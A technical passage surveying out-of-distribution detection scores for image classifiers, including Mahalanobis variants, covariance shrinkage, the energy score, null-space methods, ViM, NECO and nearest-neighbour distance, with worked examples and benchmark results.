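$$\sum_j \left[(y_j - m_{cj})^2 - \frac{(y_j - m_j)^2}{1+b_j}\right],$$

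where $m_c$ and $m$ are the class mean and the overall mean in the new coordinates. If $b_j = 0$, all the class means coincide along that coordinate, so the two terms are equal and cancel exactly. If $b_j$ is large, the second term is small and the contribution to MDS survives almost whole. RMD is thus roughly MDS restricted to the directions in which the classes lie far apart compared with their own spread.

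The between-class part has rank at most $C-1$, so at most 99 coordinates remain for a network trained on CIFAR-100. In the simulation, only the first dimension remains. Familiar points then score about 0 on average and OOD points about 56, and the AUROC is 100%. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, RMD raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. This is slightly above the best result from selecting top directions, and RMD has no cut-off to tune.

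The cancellation can also remove useful signal. In the three-dimensional example of the previous section, point A had an unusual third coordinate and an MDS of 25, while point C lay in the middle of class 1 and had an MDS of 1. The class means differ only along the first axis, so RMD gives both points a score of −0.97, within the training range of −0.97 to 1.45. Point B, between the classes, scores 17.94, well above that range. RMD would therefore be a poor choice for Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers if the signal there lies outside the directions that separate the classes.

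RMD helps most when a network has many features unrelated to the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large image collection, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. MDS had an AUROC of 67.19% and RMD 79.91%. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, RMD lost its advantage, scoring 93.09% against 94.42% for MDS. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish classes.

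But more training can also make MDS worse. On a benchmark of bacterial DNA sequences, its AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as training continued, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. RMD's AUROC improved along with the accuracy and ended at 68.98%.

### Badly estimated variances

So far we have treated the variances as known, but a detector has to estimate them from a finite sample. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (2019) points out that in high dimensions the eigenvalues of the sample covariance do not converge to the true ones, and that inverting the covariance greatly amplifies errors in the small eigenvalues.

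Random matrix theory gives the size of the error. If the true variance is 1 in all $d$ directions, the eigenvalues estimated from $n$ samples spread from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With 512 dimensions and 1,000 samples, they range from about 0.08 to 2.94. The score then gives harmless deviations along the direction with the smallest estimate about 12 times the weight they should have. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, some estimates are exactly zero.

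Shrinkage reduces the problem by mixing the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I.$$

The eigenvectors stay the same, but each eigenvalue moves towards the average eigenvalue by the fraction $\rho$. This affects the smallest eigenvalues most. In the three-dimensional example, $\rho = 0.1$ raises the variance of the third axis from 0.01 to 0.043 and lowers the other two only from 0.50 to 0.48. Point A's score drops from 25 to 5.9, which is still above the training features' average of 2.3. At $\rho = 1$, the score is proportional to squared Euclidean distance, and A is classified as in-distribution.

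The Ledoit–Wolf formula gives the $\rho$ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses it to find anomalous images, and *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies shrinkage to text classifiers with few labelled examples. This $\rho$ is not optimised for detection, since the squared error depends mostly on large eigenvalues, while the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to small ones.

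Another option is to drop the small eigenvalues. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, did this for three CLIP models, trained on paired images and text and not fine-tuned. They argue that a new dataset's features may vary along only some of the model's directions, and that dividing by near-zero variances in the rest amplifies noise. Their method keeps the top directions that hold 99% of the within-class variance, or 95% if the spectrum has a thick tail. It beat both plain MDS and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, covering near-OOD and far-OOD detection on four datasets, including one of breast-cancer tissue.

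Dropping the same 1% of variance, however, worsened anomaly detection in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, while keeping only the low-variance directions reduced performance only slightly. One possible reason is that anomaly detection often concerns small defects in otherwise identical objects, which may show up only in directions where normal images hardly vary. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) selected directions one at a time by how much they improved detection. The best ones came from both the high- and low-variance ends of the spectrum, and for most kinds of object the order of selection looked random. A direction's variance is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness for detection.

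Better estimates can't help if the weighting is unsuitable. Dividing by the variance scales down any signal in high-variance directions, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) notes that this limits how much shrinkage can help. Estimation error is also unlikely to explain failures on ImageNet. With 1.28 million training images and 768 dimensions, the formula above puts the estimated eigenvalues within about 5% of the true ones, yet the performance of MDS varies greatly between networks trained or tested on ImageNet.

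### Twenty-two networks on ImageNet

Janiak and colleagues compared MDS with RMD on 22 vision transformers, including the twelve mentioned earlier. The networks differ in size, pretraining method and whether they were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For every network, Janiak and colleagues fitted the class means and covariance to ImageNet-1K training features. Across the networks, the average FPR95 over the same five OOD test sets (NINCO, SSB-Hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures) ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% for MDS and from 26.9% to 45.0% for RMD.

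The table shows seven of the networks. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Labels used in training | MDS, FPR95 | RMD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21K | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21K | 43.6% | 33.1% |
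| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-1K | 40.2% | 39.1% |
| DINOv2 | none | 33.8% | 41.4% |

RMD had a lower average error than MDS on 15 of the 22 networks. As in Ren and colleagues' experiments, it helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes, and fine-tuning mostly removed the advantage. DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, is an exception. MDS worked well on it and RMD did considerably worse, so a lack of fine-tuning on the familiar classes is not enough to make MDS fail.

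Janiak and colleagues then looked at single directions. They defined the separation along eigenvector $j$ as the average term for OOD images minus the average term for ID images:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[(v_j^{\top}\delta)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(v_j^{\top}\delta)^2\big]\Big).$$

A large separation did not guarantee a low error. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had stronger separation in many directions than the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but detected OOD images no better, or even worse. This is possible because $S_j$ compares only averages, while the error also depends on how much the scores vary around those averages, as in the simulation with 1,024 dimensions.

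They also recomputed the score with only the $K$ highest-variance directions or only the $K$ lowest-variance ones. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. The ViT trained only on ImageNet-21K reached its best FPR95 mainly with the low-variance directions, so the high-variance terms made its full score worse.

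This is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, where the low-variance directions obscured the signal, yet RMD improved detection in both cases. RMD may help in both because the cancellation depends on $b_j$, the between-class variance relative to the within-class variance, so it can suppress directions that do not distinguish the classes, whether their variance is high or low. But with 768 dimensions and 1,000 classes, $b_j$ need not be exactly zero in any direction, so the cancellation may be only partial.

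### Predicting the error from familiar data

Janiak and colleagues correlated each detector's FPR95 with many geometric measures to see whether familiar data alone can predict if MDS will work on a network. For RMD, FPR95 correlated most strongly with the spectrum of the within-class covariance. For the class-free distance, it correlated mainly with the overall and between-class spectra, which makes sense because that distance uses only the overall covariance. The correlations for MDS fell between these two patterns.

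Janiak and colleagues combined two of the measures into a single predictor, the product $m|s|$. Here $m$ is the average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and $s$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, plotted against their rank. If the log variance falls by 0.005 from each direction to the next, $s$ is −0.005, and with an LID of 20 the product is 0.1. Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95. In their conference slides, they give a correlation of about −0.85, which is presumably negative because they used $s$ rather than $|s|$.

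Their rationale is that the two quantities compensate for each other. If familiar features vary in few directions locally, reliable detection needs very compact classes. If they vary in many, looser classes are acceptable because unfamiliar images can deviate in more ways. This would explain why neither quantity predicts the error well by itself, but not why a *smaller* product should be better.

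The relation seen across networks also does not hold when the product changes within one network. Janiak and colleagues can change the product by rescaling feature lengths, a method covered in a later section. Their rule for choosing the amount of rescaling usually picks the setting with the highest product, though on some networks it picks the lowest. If a high product caused errors, one would expect the rule to usually pick the lowest.

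There are also statistical reasons for caution. The networks are not independent, since several are versions of the same pretrained model. The predictor combines two measures from a long list, and correlations found this way tend to be weaker on new cases. All the evidence comes from vision networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, and Janiak and colleagues call the product "lossy". Müller and Hein instead attribute the differences between networks to strong variation in feature length.

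### Size and stretch

To explain why the predictor works, Janiak and colleagues split the Mahalanobis distance into two factors:

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \cdot \sum_j \frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}, \qquad p_j = \frac{(v_j^{\top}\delta)^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The first factor, the size, is the squared length of the deviation. The second, the stretch, depends only on the deviation's direction. Here $p_j$ is the share of the squared length that lies along eigenvector $j$, and the shares add up to one. In the three-dimensional example, point A's high score comes from the stretch. Its deviation is 0.5 along an axis with variance 0.01, so its size is 0.25, its stretch is 100 and its score is 25. Point B's score comes mostly from the size, because its deviation is 3 along an axis with variance 0.5, which gives a size of 9, a stretch of 2 and a score of 18.

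Janiak and colleagues use the factors to study instability, which they define as the variance of the log score across familiar images. Instability can affect detection because the threshold has to accept 95% of familiar images. If some of them have very high scores, the threshold rises and more unfamiliar images pass. Since the log of a product is a sum, instability equals the variance of the log size, plus the variance of the log stretch, plus twice their covariance. The covariance was mostly negative, so familiar features with longer deviations tended to deviate along high-variance directions.

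Three interventions changed the stretch while leaving the size alone:

- Rotating the deviations at random kept their lengths but redistributed them over the eigenvectors. The variance of the log stretch changed substantially, and that of the log size changed only by rounding error.
- Blending each image's shares $p_j$ with the average shares of all familiar images steadily reduced the variance of the log stretch. With complete blending, it fell to zero.
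- Raising the eigenvalues to a power, with the shares and the total variance held fixed, also changed the variance of the log stretch considerably.

Unlike the comparison between networks, these interventions are manipulations, but most of their results follow from the formula. A rotation cannot change a length, and images with the same shares must have the same stretch. Each intervention was also judged by how much scores varied across familiar images. The interventions therefore show that the spectrum and the shares together control the stretch, but not that a less variable stretch improves detection.

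LID and slope are more loosely linked to the instability. For each network, Janiak and colleagues fitted a formula with the log of LID, the slope and the curvature of the log spectrum, and checked whether it followed the instability as they rescaled the feature lengths. The median rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.55, depending on the number of neighbours used for LID. The interquartile range was about 0.67, so the fit was much better on some networks than on others. These figures concern the stability of familiar scores within a network, while the correlation of −0.85 concerns OOD error across networks.

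A direct test would change the spectrum of one network and measure the OOD error. The truncation experiments of Bolluyt and Comaniciu come closest, since they remove small eigenvalues and measure detection. But removing an eigenvalue also removes all information along its direction, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of stretching the directions more evenly from the effect of discarding noisy features. Shrinkage would separate the two better, because it keeps every direction and changes only the weights.

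## What does the energy score miss, and what does ViM recover?

The energy score depends on a feature only through the logits, so a change in the feature affects the energy only if it affects the logits. Some changes never do. If a vector $n$ satisfies $Wn = 0$, then

$$W(z+n) + b = Wz + b,$$

and the features $z$ and $z+n$ have the same logits and the same energy, however long $n$ is. All such vectors together form the null space of the head. Its dimension is the feature dimension minus the rank of $W$, so a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions. In the three-dimensional example, the head uses only the first coordinate, and the null space is the plane of the other two. This is why energy missed point A, (4, 0, 0.5).

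Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem by adding noise to a photograph. The noise comes from the null space of a network's weights, and it ruins the picture for a human viewer without changing the network's output.

Energy cannot detect an unfamiliar image whose feature differs from a familiar image's feature only by a null-space vector. But if an unfamiliar image's feature lies almost entirely in the null space, its logits are close to the constants in $b$. No class then has the large logit that familiar images usually produce, so the energy is high and the image is easy to detect.

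### Directions that barely change the energy

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that the energy can also barely change along some directions outside the null space. The singular values of the matrix that maps features to logits are the factors by which it stretches different directions. Along the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value $\sigma$, a step of length $t$ changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma t$ and the energy by at most $\sigma t$.

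Even a head with no null space and no small singular values leaves most directions unprotected. With $T = 1$, the gradient of the energy is

$$\nabla E(z) = -\sum_c p_c\, w_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ and $w_c$ is its row of $W$. Write $\bar w$ for the weighted average on the right. Because the log of summed exponentials is a convex function, a step of any length perpendicular to $\bar w$ leaves the energy the same or lowers it. To look less familiar, a feature has to move against $\bar w$, which for a confident prediction is nearly the weight vector of the predicted class. Energy therefore measures support for the known classes, and a feature can acquire any number of unusual properties without losing that support.

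Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to remove the weaknesses by retraining with an extra linear layer before the head, which reduces the number of feature dimensions, and a loss penalty on small singular values. Their baselines train with synthetic outliers and score images by energy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reducing the features from 512 dimensions to 100 lowered the average FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.60%. On CIFAR-10, with one of the baselines, reducing them from 128 dimensions to 96 lowered the FPR95 from 33.30% to 29.89%. Reducing them to 10, which leaves no null space if the head has full rank, raised the FPR95 to 37.18% and lowered classification accuracy from 94.85% to 89.64%. The singular-value penalty usually helped on the CIFAR datasets, but on the ImageNet subset, without the extra layer, it raised the FPR95 to 65.90%.

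These experiments are weak evidence that the null space causes the energy score's errors. The extra layer is linear, so if $A$ is its matrix, the logits are $WAz$ plus a constant. Like the old head, the product $WA$ has at most as many independent rows as there are classes. The null space in the original 512 dimensions is therefore as large as before, so any improvement must come from how the extra layer changes training.

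### The term that energy leaves out

Liu and colleagues argued for energy partly on the grounds that it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a case in which it is not. Suppose that all $C$ classes are equally common and that their features follow Gaussians with means $\mu_c$ and the same covariance $\Sigma_W$. As in the derivation of MDS, expanding the square in each Gaussian gives a term that all classes share, and it moves outside the sum:

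$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}z + \log\sum_{c} \exp\!\big(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c\big) - K.$$

The constant $K$ equals $\log C + \tfrac12\log\big((2\pi)^d|\Sigma_W|\big)$. The expression inside the exponential is linear in $z$, and it is exactly the logit that an optimal linear head computes, with weights $\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}$ and constant $-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c$. The log of the sum is therefore minus the energy, and

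$$-E(z) = \log p(z) + \tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}z + K.$$

The middle term is the reason energy does not follow the density. It grows with the square of a feature's distance from the origin and cancels the density's penalty on distant features.

Morteza and Li's example is one-dimensional, with class means at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The optimal logits are $2z - 2$ and $-2z - 2$. At $z = 2$, the centre of a class, the log density is −1.6 and the energy is −2. At $z = 10$, eight standard deviations from the nearest mean, the log density falls to −33.6, but the energy also falls, to −18. The energy score therefore ranks a point that almost never occurs as much more familiar than the centre of a class.

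The missing term has the opposite effect near the origin. From $z = 2$ to $z = 0$, the midpoint between the classes, the log density drops by only 1.3, while the energy rises by 3.3. Energy is therefore more sensitive than the density to features that shrink towards the origin and less sensitive to features that move outwards. Which matters more depends on where a network places the features of unfamiliar images.

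Morteza and Li restore the missing term by replacing each logit with minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean, then taking the log of the summed exponentials. They call this score GEM. The nearest class dominates the sum, so GEM is close to a rescaled MDS, and the two performed almost identically. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, GEM had an average FPR95 of 57.03% over six OOD datasets, compared with 73.60% for energy. On CIFAR-10, GEM's FPR95 was worse than energy's (37.21% against 33.01%), although its AUROC was slightly better. GEM matches the true density only if the features are Gaussian, an assumption that Sun and colleagues' tests rejected.

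### The head's subspace and the data's subspace

A direct remedy for the null-space problem is to measure how much of a feature lies in the null space. Cook and colleagues do this with a score called NuSA (null space analysis). They project the feature onto the row space of $W$, which contains every direction the head uses, and divide the projection's length by the feature's length. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the row space, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

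NuSA began as a training method that added the ratio to the loss. Cook and colleagues tested it on a small network that received features from a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, treating five classes as familiar and the other five as outliers. NuSA did worse than nearest-neighbour distance and two other standard outlier detectors, but better than several others. The test was somewhat artificial because the larger classifier had already learned all ten classes.

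Wang and colleagues later computed NuSA on an ordinary trained network and compared it with the residual. NuSA measures how far a feature lies outside the directions that the head uses, while the residual measures how far it lies outside the directions along which training features are large. The table compares the two scores at points A and B from the earlier example and at two new points, F and G. It also includes NECO, a ratio explained below. For the two ratios, NuSA and NECO, lower values mean less familiar. Bold marks values outside the training range on the unfamiliar side.

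| Score | Training features | A: (4, 0, 0.5) | B: (1, 0, 0) | F: (4, 10, 0.1) | G: (40, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −5 to −3 | −4.00 | **−1.13** | −4.00 | −40.00 |
| NuSA | 0.970 to 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | **0.371** | 1.000 |
| Residual | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NECO | 0.9994 to 0.9998 | **0.9923** | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| ViM | −1 to 1 | **16** | −1.13 | 0 | −36 |
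| MDS | 3 | **25** | **18** | **201** | **2,593** |

NuSA misses A because training features also have null-space components, up to about 1 along the second axis, so A's component of 0.5 along the third axis does not stand out. The residual detects A because no training feature lies more than 0.1 from the plane of the first two axes.

ViM misses F, which has an extreme second coordinate. The energy does not change along that axis because the head does not use it, and the residual does not change because the axis lies in the principal subspace. ViM adds these two terms, so its score does not change either. The same failure can occur in a real network wherever familiar images of the same class vary widely in a direction that the head does not use. On a ResNet-50 with $D = 1000$, the principal subspace and the head's null space need not share any direction, but they will if some of the 1,000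 principal directions come from variation within classes.

The missing quadratic term matters for G, which lies ten times as far out as the mean of class 1. ViM only partly compensates for that term, because its residual penalises distance only outside the principal subspace and uses plain length instead of the squared, variance-weighted length in the density. G's residual is ordinary, so it does not offset G's low energy, and G looks extremely familiar.

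### ViM's original experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the combination in 2022 with ImageNet as the familiar data. They used two networks, the ResNet variant BiT and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 for two of the four OOD datasets and the average over all four. The other two are OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.

| Score | BiT: Textures | BiT: iNaturalist | BiT: average | ViT: Textures | ViT: iNaturalist | ViT: average |
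|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.91% | 74.98% | 79.68% | 28.22% | 6.16% | 22.43% |
| Residual | 11.16% | 80.41% | 56.23% | 33.80% | 6.63% | 30.23% |
| MDS | 14.05% | 64.95% | 53.34% | 25.17% | 2.12% | 19.45% |
| ViM | 4.69% | 55.71% | 41.46% | 20.31% | 2.60% | 18.07% |

On BiT, the residual works very well on Textures, a set of surface patterns, but worse than energy on iNaturalist, a set of plants and animals. The average residual length was 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that distinguishing unfamiliar species from the animals and plants in ImageNet requires information about individual classes, which the residual lacks.

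The other two datasets fit the same pattern. The average residual length was 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 5.16 for ImageNet-O. Adding the residual to energy lowered the FPR95 by 19 points on iNaturalist, 29 on OpenImage-O, 35 on ImageNet-O and 69 on Textures. The datasets rank in the same order by residual length. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this ordering if ViM's gains on BiT come from the residual.

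On iNaturalist, ViM did better than either energy or the residual alone, even though the residual did worse than energy. The two scores must therefore make partly different mistakes. An out-of-distribution image may have weak logits but a normal residual, or confident logits but a large residual.

Textures inflates the average gain, and Wang and colleagues warn that methods can easily exploit a dataset with a single theme. Without Textures, ViM's average FPR95 on BiT is 53.7%, still well below MDS at 66.4%, the residual at 71.3% and energy at 81.6%. ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool OOD detectors. If those detectors used the network's outputs, the selection puts energy at a disadvantage. Energy's FPR95 on that dataset was 96.40%.

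The ViT result needs a different explanation, because a head with 768 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes generally has no null space. Every change in the feature therefore changes some logit. Adding the residual to energy still lowered the FPR95 from 22.43% to 18.07%, even though the residual alone was the weakest of the four scores. This makes sense because energy rises only when a feature moves against $\bar w$. The logits may contain the information that a feature is unusual, but summing their exponentials discards most of it.

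Wang and colleagues also tried four other networks. Replacing energy with ViM lowered the average FPR95 from 78.99% to 50.50% on RepVGG and from 78.39% to 52.61% on a ResNet-50 variant. The reductions were much smaller on the transformers, from 35.08% to 31.04% on Swin and from 70.14% to 69.95% on DeiT.

### Choosing $D$ and $\alpha$

The number of classes, $C$, is a natural choice for $D$, because if each class occupied a single direction, $C$ directions would contain all the training features. Wang and colleagues therefore use $D = 1000$ for BiT, which has 2,048 feature dimensions. This choice fails when there are fewer dimensions than classes, because the principal subspace would be the whole space and every residual would be zero. For such networks, they recommend a $D$ between a third and two thirds of the feature dimension, which is 256 to 512 for a ViT. They give no theoretical reason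 for that range, but they found that the exact value matters little.

NuSA has no such setting. If the head uses every direction, the projection is the whole feature and the ratio is 1 for every input. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) still reports useful results for NuSA on a ViT with 1,000 classes, presumably computed with a smaller subspace.

The constant $\alpha$ partly explains why ViM tolerates different values of $D$. A larger $D$ leaves shorter residuals, but $\alpha$ grows in proportion, so the rescaled residual has the same average whatever $D$ is.

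However, terms with equal averages can still have unequal influence. Adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking, so only the variation in each term matters. Suppose the largest logits of familiar images average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and residual lengths vary by only 5% around their mean. The rescaled residual then also averages 10, but its standard deviation is 0.5, so the energy term contributes most of the variation among familiar images. This can be an advantage, because when familiar residuals fall in a tight range, even a moderately large one stands out. But the matching rule does not ensure a tight range, and on another network the residual could vary more than the energy and dominate the ranking.

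### Dividing the residual by the feature's length

The residual grows in proportion to the feature's length, so a long feature can have a large residual without pointing in an unusual direction. Ben Ammar and colleagues use a ratio instead:

$$\text{NECO}(z) = \frac{\lVert P^{\top} z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert},$$

where the columns of $P$ are the main principal directions of the training features. A low value means that the input is more likely OOD. If NECO and ViM use the same origin and subspace, then $\text{NECO}^2 = 1 - r^2/\lVert z\rVert^2$, so NECO ranks inputs by residual length relative to feature length.

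NECO is named after neural collapse, the late-training state in which each class's features shrink to a point. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angle between each class mean and the mean of the OOD features. The angles approached 90 degrees as training continued. They prove that if the angles are exactly 90 degrees and the classes have fully collapsed, the OOD mean has a NECO score of zero for a suitable choice of subspace.

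The theorem concerns only the mean of the unfamiliar features. The features of images that each resemble a different familiar class can average to nearly zero, or to a vector perpendicular to every class mean, even though no single image's features are perpendicular to the mean of its nearest class. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover single images, and offer only a hypothesis for them.

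In their experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 39.12% for NECO, 40.67% for NuSA, 44.20% for energy, 45.56% for ViM and 62.36% for the residual. NECO and NuSA use different subspaces, but both divide by the feature's length, and both performed much better than the residual, which doesn't. The division may therefore have mattered more here than the choice of subspace.

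NECO did not beat energy on every dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.57%, against 76.40% for energy. On CIFAR-10 images, which are much closer to the training data, it scored 70.26%, against 75.25% for energy. A near-OOD image that activates the usual directions has an ordinary ratio, like point B in the table.

For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, so the reported NECO score combines geometry with the network's output, as ViM does. They recommend this multiplication whenever there are fewer feature dimensions than classes. On an ImageNet ViT, this version had an average FPR95 of 27.51% over five OOD datasets, compared with 29.46% for ViM, 30.24% for energy and 33.13% for the largest logit alone. The gap with ViM was larger on SwinV2 (59.19% against 69.82%). This version performed poorly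 on DeiT, which they suggest may be due to DeiT's unusual training, since it is trained partly on another network's predictions.

### Splitting a whitened feature

ViM's residual weights all directions outside the principal subspace equally, even if familiar features vary ten times as much along one as along another. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) first rescales the features so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. It then finds the directions along which the class means lie farthest apart. The top $N_D$ of these form the discriminative subspace, and everything perpendicular to them forms the residual subspace.

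Let $g$ and $h$ be the projections of a whitened feature onto these two subspaces. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the score is

$$\min_c \lVert g(z) - g(\mu_c)\rVert + \alpha\,\lVert h(z) - h(\mu)\rVert.$$

It sums the distance to the nearest class mean in the discriminative subspace and the distance to the overall mean in the residual subspace. The formula doesn't use the classification head, so the method also works on networks trained without one, such as CLIP.

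WDiscOOD is closely related to the Mahalanobis scores. After whitening, squared Euclidean distance is squared Mahalanobis distance, so if all the class means coincide in the residual subspace, MDS is the sum of the squares of WDiscOOD's two distances. RMD cancels the residual part, whereas WDiscOOD keeps it but adds the distances without squaring them and weights the residual distance separately. Chen and colleagues set this weight to 5 for a ResNet-50 and 1 for a ViT.

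On the ResNet-50, whitening lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 74.56% to 49.85%. When each was used alone, Chen and colleagues' whitened residual distance had a lower FPR95 than ViM's residual on both the ResNet-50 (53.74% against 56.72%) and the ViT (30.35% against 34.59%). But the full WDiscOOD score was only slightly better than MDS on the ViT, at 26.38% against 27.22%.

In the same experiments, the energy score had an AUROC of 49.84% on this ResNet-50, no better than guessing. ViM had 84.91% and its residual alone had 84.01%, so nearly all of ViM's success on this network came from the residual.

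The discriminative part of the score did better than the residual part on iNaturalist and two sets of scene photographs, but worse on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between Textures and iNaturalist, although they used a different network and defined the residual differently.

### How much of an unfamiliar feature reaches the head?

The null-space argument shows what could go wrong, but not how often. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured the share of a feature's squared length that lies in the directions the head uses. (Abrahao calls squared length "energy", which is unrelated to the energy score.) On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the share was 72.2% for familiar images and 65.3% for unfamiliar ones. The head uses at most 10 of the 512 dimensions, so a random direction would have a share of about 2%.

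Most of an unfamiliar feature therefore reaches the head. This rules out the strongest reading of Ben Ammar and colleagues' hypothesis, at least for this network, because its unfamiliar features are far from perpendicular to the familiar directions. The average feature length was 6.25 for familiar images and 5.93 for unfamiliar ones. The part of the squared length that the head uses is thus roughly 28 for familiar images and 23 for unfamiliar ones, while the part in the null space is roughly 11 and 12. On average, unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones more in the part that affects the logits than in the null-space part. The null-space part may also include an offset common to all images, since Abrahao did not subtract the mean.

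Abrahao also examined networks trained to change where OOD features lie. One method, PFS, uses auxiliary OOD images to push these features into the null space. In Abrahao's reimplementation, only 7.3% of their squared length remained in the directions that the head uses. The energy score's AUROC still rose, from 87.58% on the ordinary network to 93.74%, because features that lie almost wholly in the null space produce no large logits.

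GEODE, Abrahao's own method, instead trains the network to give synthetic outliers short features, without pushing them into the null space. Unfamiliar images then kept 93.0% of their squared length in the head's directions, and energy's AUROC again improved, by 2.25 points in the version that Abrahao measured. The share of squared length in the null space is therefore a poor guide to whether energy will work. Energy works when unfamiliar images produce smaller logits, which a network can achieve by turning their features away from the head's directions or by shortening them.

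The two methods had very different effects on nearest-neighbour distance. PFS reduced the kNN score's AUROC from 90.64% to 14.38%, so unfamiliar images were usually *closer* to the training data than familiar test images were. Abrahao explains this with a theorem. If familiar features lie entirely in the head's directions and unfamiliar ones entirely in the null space, the distance between them depends only on their lengths, not on the class. But this implies that the distances will be similar, not that they will be short. The theorem's assumption also did not hold, because with PFS familiar features had only 60.7% of their squared length in the head's directions. Familiar and unfamiliar features could therefore lie close together in the null space, which may be the real reason for the reversal.

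### Where geometry alone fails

Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, combined the two kinds of score to detect unknown objects in driving scenes, a task in which a network labels every pixel and the detector finds those that belong to unknown objects. They started from a failure of NECO in their earlier work on image classification, where simple anomalies sometimes stayed within the dominant directions of the familiar data, so the ratio looked normal. Point B, for example, lies exactly in the principal subspace and has a perfect NECO score, but its energy is far above the training range.

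They compute the energy and a version of NECO with the mean subtracted, then standardise both on familiar data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The final score weights NECO by 0.6 and energy by 0.4. Unlike ViM's $\alpha$, standardising equalises the variation of the two terms before they are weighted, so neither can dominate merely because of its scale.

On a small dataset of driving scenes, the combination had an AUROC of 85.39%, compared with 82.80% for NECO alone and 81.71% for energy alone. It also beat the predictive entropy of an ensemble, which had an AUROC of 81.24% and requires running several networks. But the ensemble was better at thresholds low enough to catch nearly every unknown pixel, where a driving system may well have to operate.

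## When does nearest-neighbour distance detect unfamiliar inputs?

The kNN score rises where training features are sparse, but how much it rises depends on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The density formula given earlier assumes that the training features fill the whole sphere. If they spread out in only $m$ directions near $z$, the exponent $d-1$ becomes $m$, and solving for the distance gives

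$$r_k = \left(\frac{k}{n\,c_m\,\hat p(z)}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $c_m$ is a constant. As *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out, the radius shrinks in dense regions and grows in sparse ones without any tuning. But in many dimensions it hardly changes. If the density falls by a factor of 1,000, the radius becomes 32 times as long when $m = 2$, 41% longer when $m = 20$, and 0.3% longer if the features fill the whole 2,047-dimensional sphere of a ResNet-50.

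Distances are also hard to compare between regions of different dimension. Suppose two classes each have 1,000 training features, one spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 1 and the other over a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1. From the centre, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.1 away in the disc and 0.79 away in the ball. A threshold that accepts the second class also accepts a feature 0.5 above the disc, even though that is five times the usual neighbour distance for the first class.

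### What the theorem assumes

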